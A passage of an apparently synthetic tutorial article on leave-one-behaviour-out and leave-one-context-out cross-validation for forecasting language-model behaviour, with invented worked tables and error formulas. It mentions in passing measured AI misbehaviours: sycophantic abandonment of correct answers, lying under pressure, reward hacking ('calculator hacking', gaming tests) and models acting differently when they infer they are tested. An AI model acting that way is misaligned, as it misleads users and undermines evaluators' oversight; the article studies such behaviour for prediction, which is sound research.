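# Leave-one-behaviour-out and leave-one-context-out cross-validation for predicting language model behaviour

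## Predicting what a language model will do, and testing the prediction

Leave-one-behaviour-out and leave-one-context-out cross-validation are two ways of testing a predictor, which here means a method that forecasts how a language model will behave. A language model is an AI system that generates text, and increasingly operates software, in response to what a user or a program gives it. A behaviour here is a kind of conduct that can be measured as a rate or a label, such as abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. A context is the setting of the measurement, which can be a topic, a type of scenario, a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model), a dataset, or the software that lets the model act as an agent. In leave-one-behaviour-out, researchers fit the predictor on every behaviour but one and test it on the one they left out. In leave-one-context-out,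 they do the same with contexts. Both methods test whether the predictor works on a kind of behaviour or context that its training data did not contain.

### Why behaviour needs predicting

Developers learn how a model behaves mostly by running evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts or tasks with a rule for grading the responses. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, point out that evaluations cover only a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may meet. Coverage is worst for long tasks that involve tools or several parties, because such tests are expensive to build and hard to measure faithfully.

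*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes two further problems with evaluations. Evaluation prompts tend to be unrepresentative because their writers pick cases likely to cause failures, and a model sometimes infers that it is being tested and behaves differently. To address these problems, the researchers took the openings of real conversations and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates in later use. But for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (gaming the standard that training rewards), the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the observed rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that miss to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. Even a very realistic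 test can therefore differ from the settings that matter.

### Records and predictors

The data are in a table. Each row, or record, lists a model, a behaviour, a context and a result. The result is a rate if the record covers many trials, or a label ("lied" or "did not lie") if it covers a single response. The figures in this example are invented.

| Record | Model | Behaviour | Context | Measured rate |
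|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | abandons a correct answer under pushback | medicine questions | 0.20 |
| 2 | A | abandons a correct answer under pushback | law questions | 0.40 |
| 3 | A | abandons a correct answer under pushback | history questions | 0.60 |
| 4 | A | lies under pressure | medicine questions | 0.10 |
| 5 | A | lies under pressure | law questions | 0.30 |
| 6 | A | lies under pressure | history questions | 0.20 |

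Blandfort and Pawar's data have this structure on a larger scale, with twelve model entries and nine evaluations, each divided into many conditions. One evaluation measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each of its conditions is one subject from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic fields, and the rate is how often the model drops a correct answer under pushback.

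A predictor uses information about a record to estimate the value in its last column. The information can come from the model's internals, past results, or a model's answers to questions.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used logistic regression to classify prompts as malicious or benign. The probe takes Llama-3.1-8B's final-layer activations at the last token (roughly, the last word fragment) of the user's message and converts a weighted sum of them into a probability that the prompt is malicious. It therefore detects a property of the input and does not predict what the model will do. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) comes closer to prediction. Its logistic regression probes detect behaviour such as deception from the activations of an answer,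 and one comparison method predicts the same labels from the context alone, before the answer exists.

A regression on past results needs no access to activations. Williams and colleagues built one as a baseline by fitting a straight line, on logarithmic scales, for each category of disallowed content. The line related earlier GPT-5-series models' scores on a set of difficult prompts to the rates those models later showed in production. They used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4, but their simulation gave a better estimate than the regression in six of nine categories. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use a more elaborate method. They give a model 16 different prompts about each case, such as a patient who may or may not need a test for kidney disease. From some of the responses they infer a single number, which they interpret as the model's degree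 of belief, and they use that number to predict the remaining responses.

Researchers can also ask a model to predict its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would behave in a given way, and the average correlation between the answers and the measured rates was 0.04, where 1 is perfect. Showing a model the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, so the gain seems to owe little to self-knowledge. A plain average of other models' measured rates, which uses no data from the model in question, predicted better, at 0.53. Asking a model requires no fitting, so training data enter only if researchers use measured results to choose the wording or to supply examples.

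### Training data, test data and folds

Probes and regressions do require fitting. The records used to set their parameters are the training data, and a fair test needs different records, the test data. *Cross-validation*, part of the user guide for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, explains that a predictor that merely repeated the labels of its training samples would get a perfect score on them but be useless on other data. This failure is called overfitting.

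Setting aside a single block of test data leaves fewer records for training, and the score can depend on which records are in the block. In k-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the records into k parts and run k rounds, or folds. Each fold uses one part as test data and the others as training data. With the six records above and k = 3, each fold uses four records for training and two for testing, so each record is used for testing exactly once. Researchers usually report the average of the three scores.

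### Four scores

The common score for labels is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases a detector catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging changes. The area equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers scores of 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four pairs of a lie and an honest answer, the probe ranks all but one correctly (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. Smolin and Wilder use a generalisation, the concordance index, which also measures correct ranking for outcomes that are not yes-or-no.

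Rates require other measures. For example, records 1 to 3 have measured rates of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, and a predictor forecasts 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50.

Mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, here (0.10 + 0 + 0.10) / 3, or about 0.07. Correlation (Pearson's r) runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely forecasts and results follow a straight line. Here it is exactly 1, because the forecasts rise in even steps just as the rates do. R-squared compares the squared misses with those of a lazy rival that always predicts the average measured rate:

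$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{S_{\text{forecast}}}{S_{\text{average}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{forecast}}$ is the sum of the squared differences between the measured rates and the forecasts, and $S_{\text{average}}$ is the same sum with the average measured rate in place of every forecast. In the example this comes to 1 − 0.02/0.08 = 0.75. As scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring* notes, the lazy rival itself scores 0, the best possible score is 1, and the score can be negative, since a predictor can be arbitrarily worse than the average.

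These measures can disagree badly. If the forecasts had been 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, the correlation would still be 1, but the mean absolute error would be 0.30 and R-squared about −2.4. Such a predictor correctly identifies which topic carries the most risk but estimates the size of the risk very poorly. Blandfort and Pawar use correlation as their main score and also report mean absolute error for predictors that give rates. They also estimate a noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach given the random error in the measured rates. Without this estimate, a low correlation could mean either that the predictor is bad or that there was little stable variation to predict.

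### The two tests

Ordinary k-fold cross-validation takes no account of where a record came from. That is reasonable if the records are independent draws from one source, and often they are not. The example in scikit-learn's guide is medical data with several samples from each patient. Samples from one patient resemble each other, and the interesting question is usually whether the predictor works on new patients. To answer it, all the test samples must come from patients who are absent from the training data. Records of language model behaviour cluster in a similar way, and they do so along two lines at once, which gives two definitions:

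- Leave-one-behaviour-out is cross-validation in which each fold withholds every record of one behaviour.
- Leave-one-context-out is cross-validation in which each fold withholds every record from one context.

A random split of the table might put records 2 and 6 in the test data. The training data would still contain pushback results for medicine and history, and a result on lying for law questions, so a predictor could estimate record 2 from the same behaviour in other contexts and from another behaviour in the same context. Leave-one-behaviour-out removes the first source of information. One fold tests on records 1 to 3 and trains on records 4 to 6, which cover all three topics but contain no pushback results. Leave-one-context-out removes the second source. One fold tests on records 1 and 4 and trains on the other records, which cover both behaviours but contain no medicine questions.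 The choice of split can change the measured performance substantially. Fomin's probe had an AUROC of 0.996 under random five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were withheld.

The choice between withholding behaviours and withholding contexts depends on how the predictor will be used, since neither test is a stricter version of the other. In *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial aimed mainly at biomedical researchers, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) say that the withheld unit must match whatever will be new when the predictor is in use. They also warn that a random split repeated many times may give nearly the same score each time and still not show how well the predictor works on new patients, because signals specific to each patient remain on both sides of every split. Someone who wants to forecast a known behaviour in a new product therefore needs to withhold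 contexts, while forecasting a kind of misconduct that nobody has yet measured requires withholding behaviours.

### Other names for the same designs

"Leave-one-behaviour-out" and "leave-one-context-out" are descriptive labels rather than established standards with a founding paper, so a search for the exact phrases is likely to miss most of the relevant work. The general form is called leave-one-group-out, both in scikit-learn and by Blandfort and Pawar, who use it to cross-validate their fitted predictors. It is called leave-one-domain-out in domain generalisation, the study of predictors that must work on data from a new source. Fomin credits the protocol to that field, renames it leave-one-dataset-out, and presents only its application to datasets of malicious prompts as new. *Latent Undertow* (2026) follows Fomin with 29 datasets, retraining each probe on 28 and testing it on the remaining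 one.

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) use a more specific label, leave-one-scenario-type-out, in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. They trained probes to recover, from a model's activations, facts about the people in a short story, such as whether someone acted intentionally or could have foreseen the harm. For stories written from templates, they used eight folds, each testing on one type of scenario and training on the other seven. They used the same kind of probe on a second set of stories, adapted from real Reddit posts, but with random ten-fold cross-validation. Only the first set of scores therefore measures how well the probes work on a type of scenario left out of training.

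These names don't show whether the withheld group is a behaviour or a context. Smolin and Wilder withhold a whole domain (kidney screening, a social deduction game called Werewolf, or the results of social science experiments), which is clearly a context. They also withhold a framing, which is one way of posing a decision, such as a bet with stated payoffs. A framing could count as a context, or as something closer to a behaviour because the model has to make a different kind of decision. A dataset can be equally ambiguous, because datasets often differ in both subject and format. The only safe way to tell is to check what the withheld records have in common.

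The abbreviation LOCO is more confusing than the names. Fomin uses it for leave-one-category-out, which withholds a whole category of attack. In materials science it stands for leave-one-cluster-out, in which an algorithm sorts similar materials into clusters and each fold withholds one cluster, as *Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation* (2022) describes. *Data-Driven Materials Discovery and Synthesis using Machine Learning Methods* (2022) credits Meredig and colleagues with introducing that method. In *Classification of Autistic and Non-Autistic Children's Speech* (2026) it means leave-one-corpus-out, with training on two of three languages and testing on the third. These methods all withhold groups of records. Leave-one-covariate-out, which *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposed, instead deletes one input variable from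 every record, refits the predictor and measures how much the error grows. This estimates how much that variable matters, but does not test whether the predictor would work in a new context.

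## How a behaviour or a context is held out, step by step

Both tests follow the same procedure and differ only in whether the groups are behaviours or contexts. With G groups there are G folds:

1. Label every record with its group.
2. Set aside every record of one group.
3. On the remaining groups, fit everything that depends on data: the scaling of the inputs, the choice of features, the tuning of settings and the predictor itself.
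4. Freeze the result, apply it to the group set aside and store the predictions.
5. Throw away everything fitted and repeat steps 2 to 4 with the next group, until every group has had its turn.
6. Compare the stored predictions with the measured results, and either average one score per fold or compute a single score over all the predictions.

### Labels and leaks

The labels in step 1 determine what the test measures. Savelka, Westermann and colleagues (2021), in *Lex Rosetta*, trained models to divide court decisions into background, analysis and outcome, and tested them on legal contexts absent from training. Their eight contexts come from seven countries. Two are American: employment cases from federal district courts, and administrative decisions from the Department of Labor. If only the Department of Labor decisions are left out, American legal English stays in the training data, so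 the fold tests transfer to a new kind of decision-maker. To test transfer to a new country, both American contexts would need the same label. To test transfer to a new language, the Canadian decisions would need that label too, because they are also in English.

Near-copies cause the same problem. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected the public scores of 84 language models on 133 benchmarks (standard tests) and built a predictor for the missing scores. It first merged variants of the same benchmark into one column, because otherwise the predictor could infer a score on one variant almost directly from the score on another. Baygin and colleagues' general rule for nested data is to write out the hierarchy and keep every descendant with its parent. For language models, the hierarchy might run from behaviour to evaluation to prompt to paraphrase. Leave-one-behaviour-out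 would then hold out a behaviour together with all its evaluations, their prompts and every paraphrase of those prompts.

Step 3 is where information about the test group most easily leaks into training. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with a constructed example of 60 cases with random labels, so no predictor can have a true accuracy above 50%. If the analyst picks the most promising features using all 60 cases before cross-validating, the measured accuracy is 93.3%. If the analyst instead picks features separately within each training fold, it is 51.7%.

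Scaling is a less obvious source of leakage because it uses no labels. Before fitting a probe, researchers often subtract the average from each activation and divide by the standard deviation. If the average and standard deviation are calculated with the withheld context included, some information about where that context's activations lie leaks into training. Baygin and colleagues note that the effect may be small in a large, uniform sample but can matter when the test data differ from the training data. In a leave-one-context-out test, they differ by design. The threshold above which a detector raises an alarm must also be set without the withheld context. Only operations that estimate nothing from the sample, such as turning fractions into percentages, are safe to do before the split.

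### What the predictor can know about an absent group

A regression usually represents categories with identity codes. Each behaviour has its own input, which is 1 for records of that behaviour and 0 for all others, and the input's fitted weight captures how common the behaviour is. If lying is withheld, its input is 0 in every training record, so changing its weight changes no training prediction and the training data cannot determine the weight. A method that penalises large weights will leave it at zero, and other methods will leave it at an arbitrary value. Either way, the code is useless for predicting lying. Designers of recommender systems call this the cold-start problem. *Regression-based Latent Factor Models* (2009) describes it for films, where models built only on users' past interactions with items predict well for old users and items but fail for new ones.

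The predictor therefore needs inputs that exist for the withheld group and that it can learn to interpret from the other groups, such as a written description. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) gathered 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o and paired each with a description of the test, with the dataset's name and all results removed. From the description alone, GPT-5 forecast the 2025 scores with a mean absolute error of 14.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23.0 for always predicting the average. Regressions fitted to numerical encodings of the same descriptions had errors of 21.2 and 21.4. The descriptions evidently held useful information, but the regressions had to learn what it implied from the other records, while GPT-5 had already learned a good deal about what makes a test hard.

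That prior knowledge is also a risk, because a language model, unlike a regression, can use what it has learned about a name. Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5 to predict a hidden benchmark score from the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 3.50 points when the prompt gave the real names of models and benchmarks and 4.70 when it did not. They suggest that memorised leaderboard results may explain some of the difference. If so, removing a behaviour's records from the table does not fully hold that behaviour out when the predictor may have read about it.

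Using activations avoids the coding problem because a model computes the same set of variables for any text. A probe fitted on some contexts can be applied unchanged to a held-out context, and the test measures whether its weights still predict behaviour there.

Using other models' results to make predictions changes what the test shows. In Blandfort and Pawar's data, other models' average rate was a good guide to the rate in the model being predicted. That average is available when a behaviour is new to one model but already measured in others. It isn't available when nobody has measured the behaviour, so a test of that case has to remove the other models' results as well. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) fine-tunes a language model to predict people's choices in one psychological task from their choices in another. Its task-held-out split similarly removes a task from training entirely, both as a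 prediction target and as an input.

### A worked table

The table below gives invented rates, in per cent, for one language model.

| Behaviour | Chat | Agent | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to pushback | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Lying under pressure | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Gaming a test | 5 | 15 | 25 |

The predictor is additive. It forecasts the rate of behaviour b in context c as

$$\hat{y}_{bc} = m + r_b + k_c$$

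where m is the overall level, $r_b$ is the amount by which the behaviour lies above or below that level, and $k_c$ is the same for the context. Least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors, sets all of these. For a behaviour or context that is absent from training, the predictor uses the average of the effects it has seen. That average is zero, because the effects are measured from the overall level. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use the same skeleton of an overall level, a row offset and a column offset, and add a correction for models that do unusually well or badly on particular kinds of benchmark.

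For the full table, m is 35, the behaviour effects are +25, −5 and −20, and the context effects are −10, 0 and +10. These values reproduce all nine rates exactly. Real data never fit this well, but the exact fit here means that every error below comes from withholding data, not from noise or a badly chosen formula.

**One cell withheld.** Suppose the missing rate is pushback in chat. The other two behaviours are each 10 points less common in chat than in agent work, and pushback in agent work is 60, so the forecast is 50, which is correct. The same reasoning recovers every other cell, and the mean absolute error is 0. (Least squares matters here. Adding the raw row and column averages and subtracting the overall average, which works on a complete table, would give 44.4.)

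When the chat column is held out, the predictor estimates each behaviour's rate only from agent work and role-play. It forecasts 65, 35 and 20 for chat, where the true rates are 50, 20 and 5, so each forecast is 15 points too high. In the role-play fold, each forecast is 15 points too low. The agent fold has no error because the agent rates happen to be midway between the chat and role-play rates. The mean absolute error over the three folds is 10 points.

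**One behaviour withheld.** Here are all three folds, with the true rate in brackets after each forecast.

| Withheld behaviour | Chat | Agent | Role-play | Error in each cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to pushback | 12.5 (50) | 22.5 (60) | 32.5 (70) | 37.5 |
| Lying under pressure | 27.5 (20) | 37.5 (30) | 47.5 (40) | 7.5 |
| Gaming a test | 35 (5) | 45 (15) | 55 (25) | 30 |

When a behaviour is held out, its forecast in each context is the average of the other two behaviours in that context, and the mean absolute error is 25. This is larger than the error for held-out contexts only because behaviours differ more than contexts in this table. The behaviours have average rates of 60, 30 and 15, while the contexts have average rates of 25, 35 and 45. In a table with similar behaviours and very different contexts, the error would be larger for held-out contexts.

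In each of these folds, the predictor correctly predicts the order of the contexts and the 10-point gaps between them. The correlation within each fold is therefore 1, even though the forecasts are off by as much as 37.5 points. But the predictor reverses the order of the behaviours, so pushback, the most common, has the lowest forecasts. This happens because the higher the withheld row is, the lower the average of the remaining rows.

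In real data, Park and colleagues found a milder version of this gap between predicting the order of scores and predicting their values. GPT-5's forecasts were often well off the true score, but when two test subsets differed only in content, it picked the higher-scoring one far more often than chance.

A single measurement of the new behaviour would correct the predicted levels in the worked table. If a developer measures pushback in chat and gets 50, the predictor can work out the row's effect and correctly forecast 60 and 70 for the other two contexts. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried this with 27 newly released models, using a predictor fitted only on older ones. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score per new model and 4.83 with five. Part of that drop occurs because the calculation counts the known scores as errors of zero. This kind of test is useful, but it is no longer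 leave-one-behaviour-out (or, in their case, leave-one-model-out), because the training data now includes part of the new group.

### Tuning with whole groups held out

Most predictors have settings that the fitting itself does not determine, such as the layer a probe reads or the size of the penalty on large weights. If researchers try twenty settings, keep the one that does best on the withheld groups and report its score, the score is too optimistic, because the test groups helped to choose the setting. Nested cross-validation avoids this by running a second, inner cross-validation inside each training set. Write D for all the data, g for the group withheld in the outer fold and h for a group withheld in the inner one. The chosen setting is

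$$\hat{\lambda}_g = \arg\min_{\lambda} \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{h \neq g} L_h\big(A_\lambda(D_{-g,-h})\big)$$

Here $A_\lambda(D_{-g,-h})$ is the whole pipeline, fitted with setting λ on data that contain neither g nor h, and $L_h$ is its average loss on group h. The researchers then refit the pipeline on all the data except g, using the chosen setting, and predict g once.

In the worked table, suppose the outer fold withholds pushback and the setting to choose is whether to include context effects. Lying and gaming remain, so one inner fold fits on lying and tests on gaming, and the other does the reverse. With context effects, the forecasts for gaming are 20, 30 and 40 against true rates of 5, 15 and 25. Each forecast is 15 points too high, so the mean squared error is 225. Without context effects, the forecast is 30 in all three contexts, and the mean squared error is about 292. The reverse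 fold gives the same two errors. The inner loop therefore selects the model with context effects, without using the measured pushback rates. Refitting on both lying and gaming then gives the pushback forecasts already shown, 12.5, 22.5 and 32.5.

The inner loop must also withhold whole groups. Baygin and colleagues warn that an ordinary random split inside a grouped outer loop can favour settings that exploit group identity, even though the outer score remains free of leakage. Suppose one setting controls whether the predictor receives identity codes for behaviours. In a random inner split, the same behaviours appear on both sides, so the codes seem very useful and the inner loop selects them. They are useless in the outer fold, where the behaviour is new. The outer score still correctly measures performance on new behaviours, but for a predictor whose settings were chosen using behaviours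 it had already seen.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos matched their inner loop to their outer one. They chose the penalty size from three values (0.01, 0.1 and 1) by hiding further scores inside each training set, in about the same proportion as in the outer split. The best value had a median error of 5.20 points in the inner loop and 4.63 in the outer one. The inner error is higher, probably because those fits had fewer scores to learn from, and it serves only to choose the penalty. Both loops hid individual scores, so this procedure tunes the predictor for filling gaps in a table. Tuning it for a new benchmark would mean hiding whole columns in both loops.

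Nesting multiplies the number of fits to G((G − 1)S + 1), where G is the number of groups and S is the number of candidate settings. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes a large search without nesting. Its probes estimate how well someone writes in a foreign language from a language model's internal representation of the text, and its leave-one-context-out test withholds one of nine collections of learners' writing at a time. The search fitted 2,295 probes, or 255 for each collection. Choosing among 255 settings with a full inner loop would require 18,369 fits. That may be feasible for small probes, but it is not feasible for a predictor that takes hours to train. To reduce the number of fits, researchers can withhold several groups at once in the inner loop, and they can also shorten the list of settings.

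The number of groups limits nested cross-validation more than computation does. With three behaviours, each inner fit learns from a single behaviour, which is a poor basis for choosing settings. It may then be better to fix every setting before looking at the results, which removes the need for an inner loop.

After the last fold, the researchers have G slightly different predictors, but they normally deploy none of them. Instead, they repeat the selection and fitting on all the groups and use the resulting predictor. This final predictor has no test score, so Baygin and colleagues use the outer cross-validation result to estimate its performance.

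### Four cases when both parts can be new

Every record pairs a behaviour with a context, and either part can be missing from the training data. That gives four cases:

| Behaviour | Context | How to test it | Mean absolute error in the worked table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Seen | Withhold single cells | 0 |
| Seen | New | Leave one context out | 10 |
| New | Seen | Leave one behaviour out | 25 |
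| New | New | Withhold one of each together | 26.7 |

Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, argued for reporting such scores separately. They tested seven methods that predict whether two proteins interact, and sorted the test pairs by whether both proteins, one or neither appeared in the training data. Every method's performance differed significantly across the three classes. In an ordinary random split, more than 99% of the test pairs had both proteins in the training data, so the usual score almost entirely measured performance on the easiest class. They estimated that this class would contain only 19.2% of all possible pairs of human proteins, while 49.2% would have one protein in the training data and 31.6% would have neither.

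In later work on their data, the method in *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* had an AUROC of 0.82 on the yeast proteins under random cross-validation, and the same when both proteins were familiar. The AUROC fell to 0.62 with one familiar protein and 0.61 with none. *SPRINT*, which compares five methods on the same datasets, also reports that performance falls from each class to the next.

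Three classes are enough for pairs of proteins, because both members are the same kind of thing and it does not matter which one is new. A drug and a protein are different kinds of thing, so Park and Marcotte ask for four separate scores for drug-protein pairs. The same reasoning applies to pairs of behaviours and contexts. A random split of a well-filled behaviour-by-context table tests almost only the case in the first row of the table above.

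Recommender systems have the same four cases, with users and items in place of behaviours and contexts. *Diverse Preference Augmentation with Multiple Domains for Cold-start Recommendations* (2022) calls the familiar case "warm-start" and distinguishes three kinds of cold start: new users, new items, and both at once. *Content-aware Neural Hashing for Cold-start Recommendation* (2020) distinguishes predictions for known users and items from predictions for new items, and notes that standard collaborative filtering, which relies on patterns in past ratings, cannot make the second kind. The analogy is limited because *Diverse Preference Augmentation* adapts its model with a few ratings of the new items before testing, so its cold start resembles the case of a behaviour that someone has already measured once or twice.

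Withholding a behaviour and a context together requires discarding some records. To test pushback in chat with both parts new, the training data can contain no pushback records and no chat records. Pushback in agent work would reveal the level of pushback, and lying in chat would reveal how chat differs from the other contexts. That leaves the four cells for lying and gaming in agent work and role-play. Their average is 27.5 and the true rate for pushback in chat is 50, so the error is 22.5. The other four cells (pushback in agent work and role-play, and lying and gaming in chat) are not used for training or testing in this score.

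In general, each fold of a full table of B behaviours and C contexts has (B − 1)(C − 1) training records, one test record and B + C − 2 discarded records. Each fold discards nearly half the records in the small table, and 17 of 90 in a table with nine behaviours and ten contexts. The discarded records can still serve as tests of the two intermediate cases, since either the behaviour or the context of each one, but not both, appears in the training data. Their scores must not be mixed with the score for the test record, whose behaviour and context are both new.

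Over all nine folds, the mean absolute error is 26.7, hardly more than the 25 for new behaviours alone, but this mean doesn't reflect how much worse the pushback forecasts became. The three pushback errors were all 37.5 when only the behaviour was new. With the context new as well, they are 22.5, 37.5 and 52.5, so their mean is unchanged but their maximum is much higher. The forecasts also no longer rank the contexts correctly. They fall from 27.5 for chat to 22.5 for agent work and 17.5 for role-play, while the true rates rise from 50 to 70.

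In many datasets, each record also identifies the language model whose behaviour was measured. If the predictor must also handle new models, the four cases become eight. Testing the hardest case, where the behaviour, context and model are all new, requires removing from the training set every record that shares any of the three with the test record.

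## What each score estimates

The behaviour and the context in a forecast can each be familiar or new, which gives four cases. A predictor has a different expected error in each case, and each kind of split estimates one of these errors. Let $y_{ij}$ be the measured rate of behaviour i in context j, $\hat{f}_D(i,j)$ the forecast from a predictor fitted to data D, and L the loss, for example the squared error. A star marks a behaviour or context that is absent from D.

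| Expected error on | In symbols | Test that estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| a new record from known groups | $\mathbb{E}\,L(y_{ij}, \hat{f}_D(i,j))$ | Withhold single records at random |
| a new behaviour in a known context | $\mathbb{E}\,L(y_{i^*j}, \hat{f}_D(i^*,j))$ | Leave one behaviour out |
| a known behaviour in a new context | $\mathbb{E}\,L(y_{ij^*}, \hat{f}_D(i,j^*))$ | Leave one context out |
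| a new behaviour in a new context | $\mathbb{E}\,L(y_{i^*j^*}, \hat{f}_D(i^*,j^*))$ | Withhold one of each together |

*A Comparative Study of Pairwise Learning Methods based on Kernel Ridge Regression* (2018) and *Generalized vec trick for fast learning of pairwise kernel models* (2020) distinguish the same four settings for pairs of objects in general. *Refactor Analysis* (Hardy, 2026) measures the fourth by withholding blocks of rows and columns together.

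The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over possible training data as well as over test records. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), Gaël Varoquaux defines the target of cross-validation as an average over test cases inside an average over training sets. A cross-validation score therefore estimates the average performance of the predictors that a procedure builds, and the deployed predictor is only one of them.

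### Reading the average as a forecast

Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, prove a condition under which a cross-validation score is unbiased, meaning correct on average. The training and test parts of each fold must be related in the same way as the full training data and the cases the predictor will later be used on. This never holds exactly, because each fold trains on less data than the final predictor will have. They set that difference aside, which is reasonable when a fold removes one record in a thousand, but removing one behaviour in six takes away a larger share of the data.

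The other requirement is that the groups, including the new one, be exchangeable. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) models this as sampling in two stages. The known groups' distributions, $P_1, \ldots, P_k$, and the new group's distribution, $P_{k+1}$, are first drawn independently from a common source Π. Each group's records are then drawn from its own distribution. If this holds, each known group can stand in for the new one, and the average over folds is a fair forecast of the score on the new group, except that each fold trains on one fewer group than is available.

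*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) uses the example of a prediction for a child in a classroom that the researchers have not sampled. Researchers can draw classrooms at random from a list of schools, but nobody has a list of all the behaviours a language model might show, and evaluators tend to pick behaviours that worry them or are easy to measure. Exchangeability is therefore an assumption about how the next behaviour will arise, and the scores can't establish it.

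A context can also be hard to predict from the others. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares the emotions and personality traits in language models' output across five contexts. Results in the video-blog context had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with results in the other four, so those four would have been a poor basis for predicting it. The average for each of the other contexts was at least 0.57.

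*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers the intermediate case, where a few observations from the test group are already available. The leave-one-behaviour-out score will usually be too pessimistic for a developer who has such observations.

### Where the gap comes from

A simple model shows how far apart the four errors can be. Suppose that each measured rate is a sum of five terms:

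$$y_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here μ is the overall mean, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$ are the effects of behaviour i and context j. The interaction $\gamma_{ij}$ is specific to each pair and would be positive if, for example, lying were more common in role-play than one would expect from the separate effects of lying and role-play. The last term is measurement noise. The four deviations from μ are independent, with mean zero and variances A (behaviour), C (context), G (interaction) and E (noise). There are b behaviours and c contexts, with one record per pair.

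*Machine individuality* (2026) fits a statistical model of this form to language models' ratings of words, with words in place of behaviours and language models in place of contexts. Each language model rated each word several times, so the fit can separate interaction from noise. With one record per pair, researchers can estimate only the sum G + E.

The predictor is again the additive one from the worked table.

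**Withholding one cell.** The remaining records reveal both effects, so A and C drop out of the error. What is left is the interaction and noise in the withheld cell, plus some error in the estimated effects. The additive fit has b + c − 1 free parameters for bc cells, so each record has a leverage (its weight in its own fitted value) of h = (b + c − 1)/(bc). For least squares, the expected squared error on a withheld record is the leftover variance divided by 1 − h. Since 1 − h = (b − 1)(c − 1)/(bc), this gives

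$$(G+E)\,\frac{bc}{(b-1)(c-1)}$$

**Withholding one behaviour.** The forecast in each context is now the average of the other b − 1 behaviours in that context. The overall mean and the context effect appear in both the forecast and the result, so they cancel. The error is the difference between one draw with variance A + G + E and the average of b − 1 such draws:

$$(A+G+E)\left(1+\frac{1}{b-1}\right) = (A+G+E)\,\frac{b}{b-1}$$

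**Withholding one context.** The same argument with the roles exchanged gives (C + G + E)c/(c − 1).

When both the behaviour and the context are withheld, the forecast is the average of the (b − 1)(c − 1) cells that share neither with the target cell, and only the overall mean cancels in the forecast error.

This example uses A = 400, C = 100, G = 50, E = 25 and b = c = 6. If rates are in percentage points, behaviours have a standard deviation of 20 points and contexts have a standard deviation of 10 points. The last column gives the root mean squared error (the square root of the expected squared error) in percentage points.

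| New to the predictor | Expected squared error | In the example | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $(G+E)\frac{bc}{(b-1)(c-1)}$ | 75 × 1.44 = 108 | 10.4 |
| Behaviour | $(A+G+E)\frac{b}{b-1}$ | 475 × 1.2 = 570 | 23.9 |
| Context | $(C+G+E)\frac{c}{c-1}$ | 175 × 1.2 = 210 | 14.5 |
| Both | $A\frac{b}{b-1} + C\frac{c}{c-1} + (G+E)\left(1+\frac{1}{(b-1)(c-1)}\right)$ | 480 + 120 + 78 = 678 | 26.0 |

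The same predictor on the same data thus has an error of 10 or 24 points, and both figures are right. Each is an average over many possible tables, and with six groups the error from a single table can be quite different.

Collecting more data doesn't close the gap. With very many behaviours and contexts, the squared errors for the three single splits approach G + E, A + G + E and C + G + E, which correspond to errors of 8.7, 21.8 and 13.2 points. The second and third squared errors therefore still exceed the first by A and C. The formula for a new behaviour doesn't include the number of contexts, so a team that measured its six behaviours in 600 contexts instead of six would forecast a seventh behaviour no better. Running more trials per record reduces only E, and cutting E from 25 to 5 lowers the error on a new behaviour from 23.9 to 23.4 points.

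Training on one behaviour fewer adds little error by comparison. The final predictor will average over b behaviours, so its expected squared error on a new one is (A + G + E)(1 + 1/b), which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 23.5 points. Leave-one-behaviour-out gives 23.9. With three behaviours the figures are 25.2 and 26.7. These figures are for a predictor that only takes averages, and the gap may be larger for one that has to learn a complicated relation from the other groups.

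### Variances in real data

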